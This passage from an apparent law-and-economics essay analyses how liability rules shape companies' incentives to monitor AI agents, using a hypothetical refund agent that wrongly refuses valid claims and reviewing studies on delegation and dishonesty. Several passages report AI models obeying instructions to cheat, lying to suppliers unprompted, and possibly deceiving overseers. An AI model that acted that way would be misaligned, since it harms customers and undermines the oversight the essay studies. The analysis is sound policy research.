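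The developer's share of the immediate gain will often be small, but the developer may profit in other ways. If 300 more shops sign up at $5,000 a year each after hearing how much the refund agent saves, the developer earns $1.5 million a year in new revenue, seven and a half times its share of the refunds. Some of those shops would have signed up even if the agent had been honest, and others would have chosen a competitor's. The developer's sales records might show which shops asked about refund savings before they signed, but not what each shop would have done if the savings had been smaller.

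## Why a company may profit from not looking

Every way of measuring the gain depends on records, and the company decides whether to keep them and whether anyone reads them. Suppose the refund retailer's managers make that decision before they switch the agent on. They think there is a 50% chance that the agent will refuse the 40,000 valid claims, which would earn the retailer $2 million. They can pay $100,000 to have people check the refusals, which would stop the misconduct completely. If nobody checks, the detection probability is 0.3.

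If ignorance is a complete defence, a company that doesn't check its AI system's logs can keep whatever the system gains through misconduct. Suppose that gain averages $1 million, allowing for the chance that no misconduct occurs, and the checks cost $100,000. A company that checks pays the $100,000 and gives up the gain, so its managers do $1.1 million better on average by leaving the logs unread.

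A shop owes refunds regardless of fault, so it can't avoid them by not looking. Some criminal law comes closer to rewarding companies for not looking. ProMarket reports that many American states, unlike the federal government, limit a company's liability to crimes involving its board or senior management.

Under strict disgorgement, the retailer keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, so the value of not looking falls to m(1 − p)g, or $700,000. Even if the retailer were always caught, not looking would be worth $0, which is better than spending $100,000 on checks. Disgorgement alone can't make monitoring profitable, because it can take away at most what the misconduct earned.

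| Rule | Value of not looking if p = 0.3 | Value of not looking if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance is a complete defence | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Strict disgorgement | $700,000 | $0 |
| Paying for the $2.5 million harm | $625,000 | –$250,000 |

Looking is worth –$100,000 in every case, so only the bottom right-hand cell gives the managers a reason to do it.

Strict disgorgement doesn't even encourage precautions that cost nothing. If adding "pay every valid claim" to the agent's instructions cut the chance of misconduct from 50% to 30%, the retailer's expected profit from misconduct would fall from $700,000 to $420,000. Managers who cared only about profit would leave that instruction out.

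The knowledge rule in section 51 of the Restatement is only slightly worse in this respect. It lets a retailer that didn't know of the violation keep its $300,000 Christmas profit when caught, which adds 0.5 × 0.3 × $300,000, or $45,000, to the value of not looking. So for refunds, the low chance of getting caught discourages checking far more than the difference between the two rules does.

### A penalty that pays for the checks

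Now add a penalty F, which the retailer pays on top of disgorgement if it gets caught. Looking is the better choice when:

m(pF − (1 − p)g) > c

With these numbers, F has to be more than about $5.3 million. The detection multiplier already requires about $4.7 million of that, which only removes the expected profit from misconduct. The other $0.7 million or so, c ÷ (mp), makes the checks worth their cost.

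The answer depends most on the detection probability, p. If p were 0.6, a penalty of $1.7 million would be enough, but if p were 0.1, it would have to be $20 million. Lost customers and bad press have the same effect as part of F, so a famous retailer may need a smaller penalty than an obscure one.

The required penalty also depends on how likely the managers think misconduct is. If they put the chance at 1%, F would have to be $38 million. A lawmaker shouldn't want a penalty that high, because the retailer would be spending $100,000 to avoid an average of $25,000 of harm. But if the managers say 1% only because they have never read about agents refusing refunds, publishing the research may be cheaper than raising the penalty.

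### Checks that create evidence

Real checks miss some misconduct, and they leave behind reports, emails and employees who know what happened. Suppose the retailer's checks cut the chance of misconduct from 50% to 25% but raise the chance that any misconduct is detected from 30% to 80%. Without checks, the chance that the agent breaks the law and the retailer gets caught is 50% × 30%, or 15%. With checks, it is 25% × 80%, or 20%, so a bigger penalty makes checking less attractive.

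| What the checks do | Penalty needed on top of disgorgement |
|---|---|
| Stop all misconduct | $5.3 million |
| Halve it, without affecting detection | $6 million |
| Halve it and raise detection to 0.4 | $10 million |
| Halve it and raise detection to 0.8 | No amount is enough |

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, set out this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a simple example. If a firm doesn't monitor its employees, five will break the law, each with a one in five chance of being detected. Monitoring reduces the number to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two. If the fine for each detected violation is F, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the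 monitoring. The firm therefore loses money by monitoring, however large the fine is.

Monitoring can also be a poor investment for a firm even when it reduces the fines the firm expects to pay. In another version of the example, monitoring leaves two wrongdoers, each with a one in three chance of detection, so the firm's expected fines fall from F to two thirds of F. Let h be the harm from each wrong. If the fine is 3h, the harm divided by the new detection probability, the firm saves only h, although monitoring prevented three wrongs that would have done 3h of harm in total. A fine of 9h would raise the saving to 3h, but the firm would then expect to pay three times the harm of every remaining wrong, and might give up worthwhile business to avoid that.

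The evidence problem arises in practice. American prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and the company can't refuse by invoking a right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own trading records and taped phone calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

Arlen and Kraakman's argument needs some changes before it fits AI agents. In their model, monitoring works mainly by making employees fear punishment, but an AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so somebody has to correct it. One correction can apply to every later claim, whereas sacking one dishonest clerk leaves the others in place. They accept that a firm may have a reason to monitor even under strict liability if catching a wrongdoer prevents further wrongs.

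An agent's log also exists before anyone reads it. If an investigator can get all 60,000 entries anyway, a manager who reads them adds little evidence of what the agent did. Reading them does create evidence of what the company *knew*, which is irrelevant under strict disgorgement but can lead to a penalty under a knowledge rule. So the discouraging effect is probably weaker for a retailer that logs everything automatically, and stronger for one that can choose not to keep logs or that escapes a penalty by not knowing.

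### Penalising only the companies that didn't look

One solution is to take the gain from every company but penalize only those that failed to check. If checks halve misconduct and raise the chance of detection to 0.8, a retailer that checks expects to keep 0.25 × 0.2 × $2 million, or $100,000, from undetected misconduct, which exactly covers the cost of the checks. A retailer that doesn't check expects to lose money once the penalty exceeds about $4.7 million. When both retailers faced the same penalty, no amount made checking more profitable than not checking.

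Arlen and Kraakman favour a rule of this type, which they call composite liability, but they would charge careful companies more than the gain. A careful company would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is $2.5 million ÷ 0.8, or about $3.1 million. The total bill for a company that didn't look would then have to exceed $8.2 million.

A duty to monitor also deals with threats that nobody has a reason to carry out. Suppose a brokerage tells its staff that it will review their recorded calls, and they believe it, so only three of them cheat. If the firm skips the reviews, it expects to pay 3 × 1/5 × F, or 0.6F. If it does them, it expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost. It will therefore skip them, and the staff can work this out. Under a duty, the firm needs the reviews to escape liability, so the threat becomes believable. (This matters for AI agents only if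 they behave differently when they expect someone to check.)

The law could also keep a company's internal checks out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman dislike such privileges, partly because they also stop the authorities from using an audit against the employees who broke the law. A privilege would be even worse for refunds, because the protected log review might be the best record of which customers are owed money.

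### Paying to learn about the risk

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, reached a more optimistic result about strict liability in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), people who must pay for any harm they cause have the right incentive to find out how dangerous their activity is. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether a court considers the decision to stay uninformed or only the care taken.

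Suppose the retailer can spend $5,000 to run its agent on old claims and learn for certain whether it would refuse valid ones. Suppose also that the retailer always has to pay for the full $2.5 million of harm, and that checks again stop all misconduct. Without the trial, it would buy the checks, because they cost $100,000 and it would otherwise expect to lose $250,000. With the trial, it would buy them only if the agent failed, so its average cost would be $55,000, including the $5,000 for the trial. The trial saves it $45,000 on average.

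Under strict disgorgement with a detection probability of 0.3, the same trial is worth nothing to the retailer, because it would skip the checks whatever the result. It therefore has no reason to spend even $5,000 on the trial.

Shavell and Arlen don't really contradict each other. Bajtelsmit and Thistle use a version of the model in which an accident reveals how dangerous the activity was and courts make no mistakes, so learning about the risk in advance can't make a company more likely to pay. It is reasonable to assume that a lorry crash reveals the danger, but not that a refused refund does, because each customer sees a single refusal and the pattern may appear only in the company's logs.

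Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company with access to insurance may prefer not to know how risky its agent is, under strict liability as well as negligence. A company that doesn't know the risk can buy cover at an average price, but if it finds out that the agent is dangerous, its insurer may charge more. Insurers could counter this by refusing to cover untested agents.

### Credit for owning up

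Suppose a manager opens the logs in December and finds that the retailer has already kept the $2 million. If strict disgorgement is the only sanction and the detection probability is still 0.3, staying silent costs $600,000 on average and reporting costs $2 million, so a manager who thinks only about money will stay silent.

With a penalty of $5.4 million as well, silence costs 0.3 × $7.4 million, or $2.22 million. The retailer will report itself if the penalty for doing so is below $220,000, a discount of about 96%. A discount can work only if the full penalty is large. If the full penalty were only $4 million, silence would cost $1.8 million, and the retailer would keep quiet even if reporting spared it the whole penalty.

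Opening the logs may itself make detection more likely. If it raises the probability to 0.8, staying silent has an expected cost of $5.92 million, and the retailer would report itself even if it still had to pay a penalty of $3.9 million. Managers would then be keen to confess because of the same evidence that made them reluctant to open the logs. But a discount just big enough to make them confess may be too small to persuade them to look in the first place.

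The United States relies heavily on this approach. Arlen (2022) describes a system that holds companies broadly liable for their employees' misconduct and rewards those that report themselves and cooperate fully. Arlen credits this system with producing more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country has reached. But Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks American corporate criminal liability "largely fails" as a deterrent and objects, among other things, to generous credit for compliance plans that have failed.

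A discount for reporting gives the authorities a case they might never have found, while a discount for having a plan that didn't work only reduces the penalty that was supposed to give the company a reason to run checks.

### When the logs are missing

A retailer might also delete its logs. If that cuts the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of not looking under strict disgorgement rises from $700,000 to $900,000, so deletion is worth $200,000 to the retailer.

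A court could presume that all $3 million of refused claims were unlawful, but that wouldn't be enough to deter deletion here. If the agent breaks the law, a retailer that kept its logs expects to pay 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, while one that deleted them expects to pay 0.1 × $3 million, or $300,000. To remove the advantage of deletion, the court would have to presume a gain of $6 million, twice the total value of the refused claims. The $3 million presumption would be just enough if deletion cut the detection probability only to 0.2. So a presumption works well when everyone knows about the wrong and the logs would only have shown its size, but poorly when deleting the logs hides the wrong itself.

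A legal duty to keep logs is easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for last month's file without first suspecting wrongdoing. If inspectors visit one retailer in five, a fine of more than $1 million for missing logs would outweigh the $200,000 benefit of deleting them. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, and six months may be too short if customers take a year to notice a pattern.

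Log duties can also make looking no riskier than not looking. Suppose regulators use the logs so well that the detection probability is 0.8 whether or not the retailer reads them. If checks still halve the chance of misconduct, a penalty of just over $1 million is enough to make them worthwhile, even if it applies to every company that gets caught. This is the best result of any remedy here, but it depends on the regulator actually asking for the logs, since keeping them has no effect if neither the company nor the regulator reads them.

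Regulators can check a sample of entries rather than read every one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies can use secrecy to hide self-serving choices in their algorithms. They suggest that lopsided errors should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. An agent that is merely error-prone should make mistakes in both directions, so if a sample showed that a refund agent wrongly refused 200 claims for every one it wrongly paid, the retailer would have to explain why or open more of its records.

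### Reasonable procedures

The British offence of failing to prevent fraud, the model for Slabe's proposal, goes further. It took effect in September 2025 under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 and covers fraud by an employee, agent or other associated person even if no senior manager knew. To defend itself, the organisation has to prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures or that it wasn't reasonable to expect any. The fine has no upper limit.

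Managers gain much less from ignorance under a rule like this. The *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness protects people who never suspected anything, but under this rule a manager who never thought about fraud will struggle to show a court any procedures for preventing it.

It probably wouldn't apply to the refund retailer, though. Somebody has to commit fraud, which requires dishonesty, and "agent" here means a person or company acting for the organisation, not software. If no human was dishonest, the retailer may have had no fraud to prevent. A version for AI would have to be based on what the system did, as Slabe's proposed American offence is.

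Lawmakers would also need to decide whether a company that checks its AI system can keep the profit from misconduct the checks fail to prevent. If checks costing $100,000 a year halve the chance of misconduct to 25%, and the company can keep the $2 million gain when misconduct still occurs, it expects to make 0.25 × $2 million − $100,000 = $400,000 a year. It would have no reason to look for better checks. The defence should therefore remove the penalty but still require disgorgement.

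Even then, companies might use AI agents too much. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that people who can escape liability by taking care will engage in a risky activity too often, because they don't pay for the harm they still cause. A retailer that returns every wrongly refused $50 still doesn't pay for its customers' wasted time. This is why Arlen and Kraakman would charge even careful companies for the harm.

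Courts may also mistake paperwork for care. *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on American corporate liability, says courts and agencies typically ask whether a company had internal compliance structures. Suppose a retailer can buy a $10,000 compliance manual that stops no misconduct but that courts accept as proof of care half the time. If real checks would stop all misconduct, the penalty needed to make them the better choice roughly doubles to $10.5 million. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that Arlen opposes a compliance defence and would leave leniency to prosecutors.

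Some precautions are easier to fake than others. A court can see whether a brokerage recorded its calls, but not how carefully anyone listened to them. Shavell similarly points out that a court can hardly include how often a driver checks the mirror in a legal standard. A regulator could test the staff who check a retailer's refund decisions by adding 50 wrongly refused claims to the ones they review and counting how many they catch. A retailer whose staff caught 45 would have much better evidence of reasonable procedures than one that could show only a detailed manual.

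All of this assumes that checks can work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that monitoring may be ineffective when agents make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) adds that oversight is expensive and that an agent may deceive its overseers, although a company that fails to supervise its agent could still be liable for negligence.

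These worries are fairly minor for refunds, because a person with the receipt and the returns policy can usually tell whether a refusal was wrong. An agent negotiating with suppliers is harder to check. Someone who reads "we currently pay $1.00" has to find the latest invoice to learn that this is a lie. If $100,000 of checks prevented only one case of misconduct in ten, the penalty needed to justify them would rise from $5.3 million to $11.3 million, even if the checks created no new evidence. With a penalty that large, many companies would do better to have a person negotiate.

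## Evidence on whether sanctions make companies look or look away

The calculations about monitoring assume that managers care only about money, but most people will give up some profit to avoid feeling dishonest. An AI agent may weaken this restraint, because a manager can ask it for profit without mentioning cheating.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, described in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each spot they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

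In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were much the same.

| How the rolls got reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
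| The participant chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The people with the dial were in the most similar position to the refund retailer's managers, who told their agent only to maximise profit.

The figure of 12–16% is weaker evidence of deliberate dishonesty than it looks, because the dial had seven settings and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have been honest one time in seven, or 14%. Stronger evidence is that between a third and a half of the people who chose a dishonest setting chose "maximize profit", where random choice would have put only a sixth of them. Köbis and colleagues' main findings also held when they changed the labels on the dial and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of the three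 categories of honesty.

The researchers think the dial offers plausible deniability, since nobody who uses it has to say "report a six when I roll a one". That can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules had to say exactly that to cheat, and about 25% of them still did, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. Perhaps people find it easier to cheat when something else does the reporting, even if they explicitly told it to cheat. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings, but found no clear pattern. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people cheat more when they can give a vague instruction, but weaker evidence of why.

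None of the participants risked a fine or had to give back the extra cents, so the experiments can't show whether disgorgement works better than a penalty. They do suggest that some people will choose a vague instruction even when the law gives them no reason to. A rule that excuses ignorance would give them one. Strict disgorgement would remove that legal reason, but a manager could still feel better about a dishonest profit if nobody had openly asked the agent to be dishonest.

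It is hard to guess how large the effect would be in a company. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and $2 million is more tempting. But managers also have careers to lose and colleagues who may object. The participants were members of the American public recruited online, and the die-roll task involved no customer waiting for a refund.

### Clerks who refuse and models that obey

Most companies instruct AI agents in words. In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a chatbot on how to report the rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from the chatbot than from the human. Requests for cheating were far less common than with the dial, probably because participants had to write about how to report the rolls. A manager who has to write a refund policy is in a similar position, but one whose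 whole prompt is "maximise profit" is more like the person with the dial.

The researchers then recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Humans obeyed 42% of the fully dishonest requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%. GPT-4 also obeyed more often in a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings. The Red Cross received 35% of the amount declared. In this game, humans obeyed 26% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 obeyed 61%.

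This matters because reluctant employees are a form of monitoring. Suppose a manager tells ten clerks to refuse valid refunds, and each independently has a 42% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about one in 6,000. Real clerks influence each other, so the true chance would be higher, but the manager would still risk one of them refusing or calling a regulator. A company that uses one model for every claim doesn't have that problem. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

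They also tried adding three messages to discourage cheating: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. Each appeared either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's request. Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Any one of the messages made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. In the tax game, milder reminders at the end of the request also worked, except on Llama.

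A person who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating to the request. The result is more useful to a deployer that wants honest refunds. Its software could add "you are not permitted to refuse a valid claim" after every customer's email at almost no cost. But the monitoring model shows that under disgorgement alone, a retailer that cares only about profit has no reason to do this.

The researchers also ran these tests in January 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made newer models from the open-weight Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families more honest in a set of moral dilemmas. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a game in which AI agents announced their next move before making it. They made false announcements 44% of the time when the rules didn't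 permit lying and 65% of the time when the rules did.

The 44% probably overstates how much the agents deceived each other, since it counts an agent as dishonest if it threatened an attack and then didn't attack. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up no more than about 2% of announcements. The test that matters here is whether a model obeys a person who tells it to cheat, and neither paper repeats it on a current model. Even a low rate of obedience wouldn't settle the matter, because some recent models in Andon Labs' simulated shops lied to suppliers when nobody had asked them to.

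Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But it also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone to decide on their behalf how much money to give away, and tended to pick whoever would give least. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants choosing an agent based on its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine.

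That last result may apply best to deployers, because most of them choose a model instead of building one. A shop might try three models for a month and keep the one that earned the most. If that model earned more because it refused valid claims, the shop would have selected for cheating, possibly without knowing. The participants could see the dishonest reports, but a shop that looked only at each model's profits would see less, and under a knowledge rule it would have a reason not to look further.

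### Insiders who must hand back their profits

The best evidence on a rule that applies regardless of knowledge comes from share trading. Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers a company's directors, officers and large shareholders. If a director buys 1,000 of the company's shares at $20 in March and sells them at $26 in June, she owes the company her $6,000 profit, even if she had no inside information. Early drafts covered only the improper use of inside information, but Congress dropped that limit because impropriety would be hard to prove.

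White (2020), in *Insider Trading*, explains how private lawyers enforce the rule. Insiders have to report their trades publicly. A lawyer who spots a purchase and a sale less than six months apart gets a client to buy one share in the company, then writes to demand that the insider return the profit. The lawyer typically receives 10% to 50% of the money. Few cases reach court because there is no real defence.

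In the monitoring model, this means the probability of detection is close to 1, so breaking the rule earns nothing. The rule can also take slightly more than the gain. Courts match the cheapest purchases with the most expensive sales, so an insider can owe a "profit" on a series of trades that lost money overall.

*Does Section 16b Deter Insider Trading by Target Managers* (Agrawal and Jaffe, 1995) tests whether section 16(b) deterred managers from buying shares in their own company before it was taken over in a merger. Shareholders of the target have to give up their shares in a merger, so a manager who bought in the previous six months can't avoid the rule by waiting to sell. The study covers 1941 to 1961, when nobody enforced any other insider trading law, so section 16(b) was the only legal reason not to buy.

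Managers' purchases fell significantly before merger announcements, as expected if the rule worked. Oddly, their sales didn't fall, even though a manager who expects a takeover to raise the share price can profit by postponing a planned sale, without any liability under section 16(b). If these managers wanted to exploit what they knew, they missed the safest way to do it. Perhaps many were honest people who avoided buying because they would have had to return the profit. That would still be deterrence, but it wouldn't show that the rule stopped people who would otherwise have cheated.

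Managers have been less restrained in more recent decades. Agrawal and Nasser (2012), in *Insider Trading in Takeover Targets*, compared insiders at about 3,700 takeover targets between 1988 and 2006 with insiders at other companies. In the six months before a takeover announcement, insiders at the targets bought less than usual but cut their sales even more, so the dollar value of their net purchases rose by about 50%. Davis, Khadivar and colleagues (2020), in *Insider trading in rumored takeover targets*, studied a sample of 1,642 American firms and also found that insiders' net purchases rose in the year before the first takeover rumour.

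Agrawal and Nasser think section 16(b) explains the fall in buying, since private lawyers enforce it and the main insider trading rule seems to do little about trades that insiders report. This is plausible but not very secure, because the fall was statistically significant for mergers but not for the other two kinds of takeover they examined, and by 1988 other laws may also have deterred insiders.

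Insiders must return the profit from a purchase and sale completed within the six-month limit, but can keep it after that. Cziraki and Gider (2019), in *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading*, used trades reported from 1986 to 2013 and found that insiders were 104% more likely to complete a purchase and sale just after the limit than just before it. The trades completed just after the limit also earned more than twice as much. This is strong evidence that insiders notice the rule and time their trades to avoid it.

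The sums are modest. Insiders who closed a trade just after the limit made up 0.5% of the sample, and their median abnormal profit (the profit the market would not explain) was about $2,500 a year. Waiting is also legal, and it can reduce the insider's profit because the information may be stale by then.

White's own study is the most useful for comparing strict disgorgement with a knowledge rule. Courts apply section 16(b) to one class of shares at a time, so an insider at a company with two classes can buy one, sell the other two months later and keep the profit. Rule 10b-5, the main insider trading rule, still applies to these trades and carries fines and prison sentences. But the authorities have to prove that the insider knowingly used private information, and the SEC brings only about 50 such cases a year.

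White found roughly 1,000 of these trades at a few dozen companies. They beat the market by about 0.15 percentage points a day. A typical trade that began with a purchase lasted 105 days and made about $30,000 more than market movements would explain. Insiders had to report these trades like any others, so secrecy doesn't explain the profits. The severe rule, which depends on what insiders knew, seems to have restrained them less than a mild one that only takes the profit, regardless of their state of mind.

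The sample is small, and the insiders who bother to trade across two classes may be the ones with something to exploit. If so, the figure overstates what insiders in general would do without section 16(b). White argues that the figure is more likely to be too low, because trading across classes is harder than trading in one. Both are possible, but I don't expect any single correction to remove a gap this large.

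This supports the strict view most where a regulator can identify the violation from a record alone. Anyone can compare two dates, but judging whether a refund refusal was lawful requires the receipt and the returns policy. No public register lists refused refunds, and no lawyer earns a share of the money a retailer returns. Under a strict rule without such records and incentives, violations would be much less likely to be detected than they are under section 16(b).

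The share trading studies also can't show whether a strict rule would make a company read its agent's logs, because they measure trading, and a director always knows that she has bought shares. Strict rules have drawbacks too. *Insider Trading Deterrence Versus Managerial Incentives* points out that section 16(b) can make managers less willing to own shares in their own company, although ownership gives them a reason to run it well.

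### Executives who must return their pay

A clawback lets a company recover pay that an executive received because the company's accounts were wrong. If an executive got a $500,000 bonus but would have got $300,000 on the correct figures, the company can take back $200,000. Like disgorgement, a clawback removes only the gain.

Some clawbacks have a knowledge requirement and some don't. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC could recover pay from chief executives and finance chiefs only if misconduct had caused an error in the company's accounts. Chan and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, report that by September 2011 the SEC had succeeded in only five cases against executives whom it accused of no other violation, although hundreds of companies corrected their accounts every year. They blame the agency's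 limited resources and the law's vagueness about what counts as misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dropped the misconduct requirement and required companies' boards to collect the money. Its rules took effect for listed companies only in 2023.

Most of the early evidence therefore comes from clawbacks that companies adopted voluntarily, which usually applied only when there had been misconduct. Chan and colleagues compared companies that adopted a clawback, before and after adoption, with companies that had none. Restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, fell more at the adopters. Their auditors also charged less, finished sooner and were less likely to report serious weaknesses in internal controls.

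This could mean that executives looked harder for errors, or that everyone looked less. Because a restatement triggers a clawback, an executive who wants to keep a bonus has a reason not to find errors, and an auditor who charges less may be doing less work. Chan and colleagues point out that investors put more weight on the companies' reported earnings after adoption, which suggests that the accounts had improved. But investors can't see undiscovered errors, and may have taken the clawback as a sign of honesty. Refunds would raise the same problem. If retailers reported half as many wrongful refusals after a new rule, a regulator would need its own sample of claims to know whether the agents had improved or the staff had stopped checking.

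Chan and colleagues suggest that the stricter Dodd-Frank clawback should work because the weaker, voluntary ones seem to. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the stricter rule gives executives a stronger reason both to prevent mistakes and to keep quiet about the ones they find. Suppose an executive finds an honest mistake that raised last year's bonus by $200,000. Correcting it would cost the executive $200,000 under the stricter rule, which doesn't require misconduct, but nothing under a clawback that does. The manager who opens the refund logs in December faces the same conflicting incentives.

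The same team later asked whether the companies had become more honest or had just changed their methods. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015), they matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that hadn't, and looked at two ways of making profits seem higher. A company can skew its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or it can change the business itself, for example by cutting research to save money this year.

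After adopting clawbacks, companies did less of the first and more of the second, and total manipulation rose slightly. The shift was concentrated in companies with high growth prospects and in those whose investors traded in and out quickly, where missing a profit target would hurt most. Profits and share performance improved at first, but the gains disappeared after three years.

A matched comparison can't rule out every other difference between companies that chose a clawback and companies that didn't. The shift is still plausible, because auditors and regulators rarely object when a company cuts its research budget. A refund agent could respond to disgorgement similarly. If refusing valid claims stopped being profitable, it might require a photograph of the original packaging and take three weeks to answer each email. Some customers would give up, and the retailer might have broken no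 law. Disgorgement would then have removed the gain from unlawful refusals without helping those customers much.

Clawbacks also take money from the person who made the decision. When a court orders a company to give up $2 million, the shareholders pay, and the manager who never opened the logs may keep a bonus based on the savings. Clawbacks and section 16(b) may therefore deter people more than disgorgement from a company would. A company could narrow this difference by making wrongful refusals grounds for recovering a manager's bonus.

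### Patents that engineers avoid reading

American patent law can reward ignorance. A court can award a patent owner up to three times its damages, but judges mostly reserve the increase for deliberate or similarly serious infringement. A company that never read the patent can more easily argue that it didn't infringe deliberately, so some companies tell their engineers not to read other firms' patents.

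The advice can make sense for the company and still be bad for everyone else. Suppose a new toaster has a 10% chance of infringing someone's patent, with damages of $1 million. If the engineers read the relevant patents, they can design around most of them and cut the risk to 4%. But if the toaster still infringes one, the patent owner can show that the engineers had seen it, and a court may triple the damages. If they don't read the patents, the company expects to pay 10% × $1 million, or $100,000. If they do, it expects to pay up to 4% × $3 million, or $120,000, plus the cost of the engineers' time. So the company tells them not to read patents, which makes infringement more than twice as likely.

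The same arithmetic applies to a check on an AI agent that prevents some misconduct but creates evidence of the rest. The result depends on how likely a court is to raise the damages. If a judge tripled them only half the time, reading patents would cost an average of $80,000, and would be worthwhile if it took less than $20,000 of the engineers' time. Congress also made it safer not to ask a lawyer about a patent. Since a 2011 reform, a patent owner can't use a company's failure to get that advice as proof that it infringed willfully.

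The advice shows that some companies and their lawyers take the incentive seriously, but not how many engineers follow it or how many infringements they would otherwise have avoided. Reading patents is also more work than reading refund logs. An engineer may face thousands of documents in legal language and still not know whether a product infringes, whereas an afternoon's reading would reveal a serious problem with refunds. The retailer therefore has less excuse for its ignorance, though that ignorance is just as profitable if the law rewards it.

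### Putting a price on not looking

A small change to the die-roll experiment would test the sanctions directly. Suppose the program has a 50% chance of reporting ten sixes, which would earn the participant an extra 25 cents. The participant can pay 2 cents to see the reports and correct them before they are submitted. Afterwards, an auditor checks 30% of participants. The experimenters could then compare three rules.

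| What happens if the auditor finds false reports | Average result of not looking | Average result of looking and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| The participant loses the extra money only if they looked | +12.5 cents | –2 cents |
| The participant always loses the extra money | +8.75 cents | –2 cents |
| The participant also pays an 80-cent fine | –3.25 cents | –2 cents |

People who cared only about money would look only under the third rule. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that many people would behave differently, since 95% reported honestly when they did the reporting themselves. The most interesting comparison would therefore be between the first two rules. If far fewer people looked under the first than the second, the excuse for ignorance would be making them look away. Excusing ignorance would do less damage than its critics fear if just as many people looked under both.

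It would be worth repeating the experiment with managers, larger sums, and a customer who loses the money, because participants might otherwise treat it as a puzzle about dice.

AI agents need a separate test, because an agent has to learn about a penalty from its instructions. Köbis and colleagues added reminders and bans to their requests, but none of these messages included a penalty. Claude Opus 5's attention to penalties in its simulated shop suggests that stating one might change how an agent behaves. But if the deployer's prompt mentions only profit, even a very large fine may have no effect on the agent.

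An experimenter could tell an agent that inspectors find 30% of wrongly refused $50 claims and make the shop pay them. Refusing valid claims would still be profitable, saving the shop an average of $35 each. The experimenter could then add a fine for each wrongful refusal that inspectors find, which would make refusing unprofitable above about $117. An agent that refused valid claims with a $100 fine but paid them with a $130 fine would be obeying the law only when breaking it lost money. An agent that paid them in every version would be safer to deploy, especially for a company that doesn't know its chance of getting caught.

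## Who should receive the money

A $130 fine for refusing a $50 refund deters a company equally well whether the money goes to the customer, the state or a charity, because deterrence depends on how much the company pays and how likely it is to have to pay. The recipient does matter for compensation. If the Treasury keeps the whole fine, the customer has still lost $50.

Who receives the money can affect which companies get caught. Customers who expect to get their money back have more reason to complain, which makes the company more likely to get caught. An agency that keeps what it recovers may have a reason to pursue a rich company before a poor one that did more harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1366 (Maienschein)* (2023), a bill analysis, describes a state financial regulator whose recoveries go into a fund that pays for its own enforcement work. Sending the money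 to the Treasury removes that incentive but doesn't help victims.

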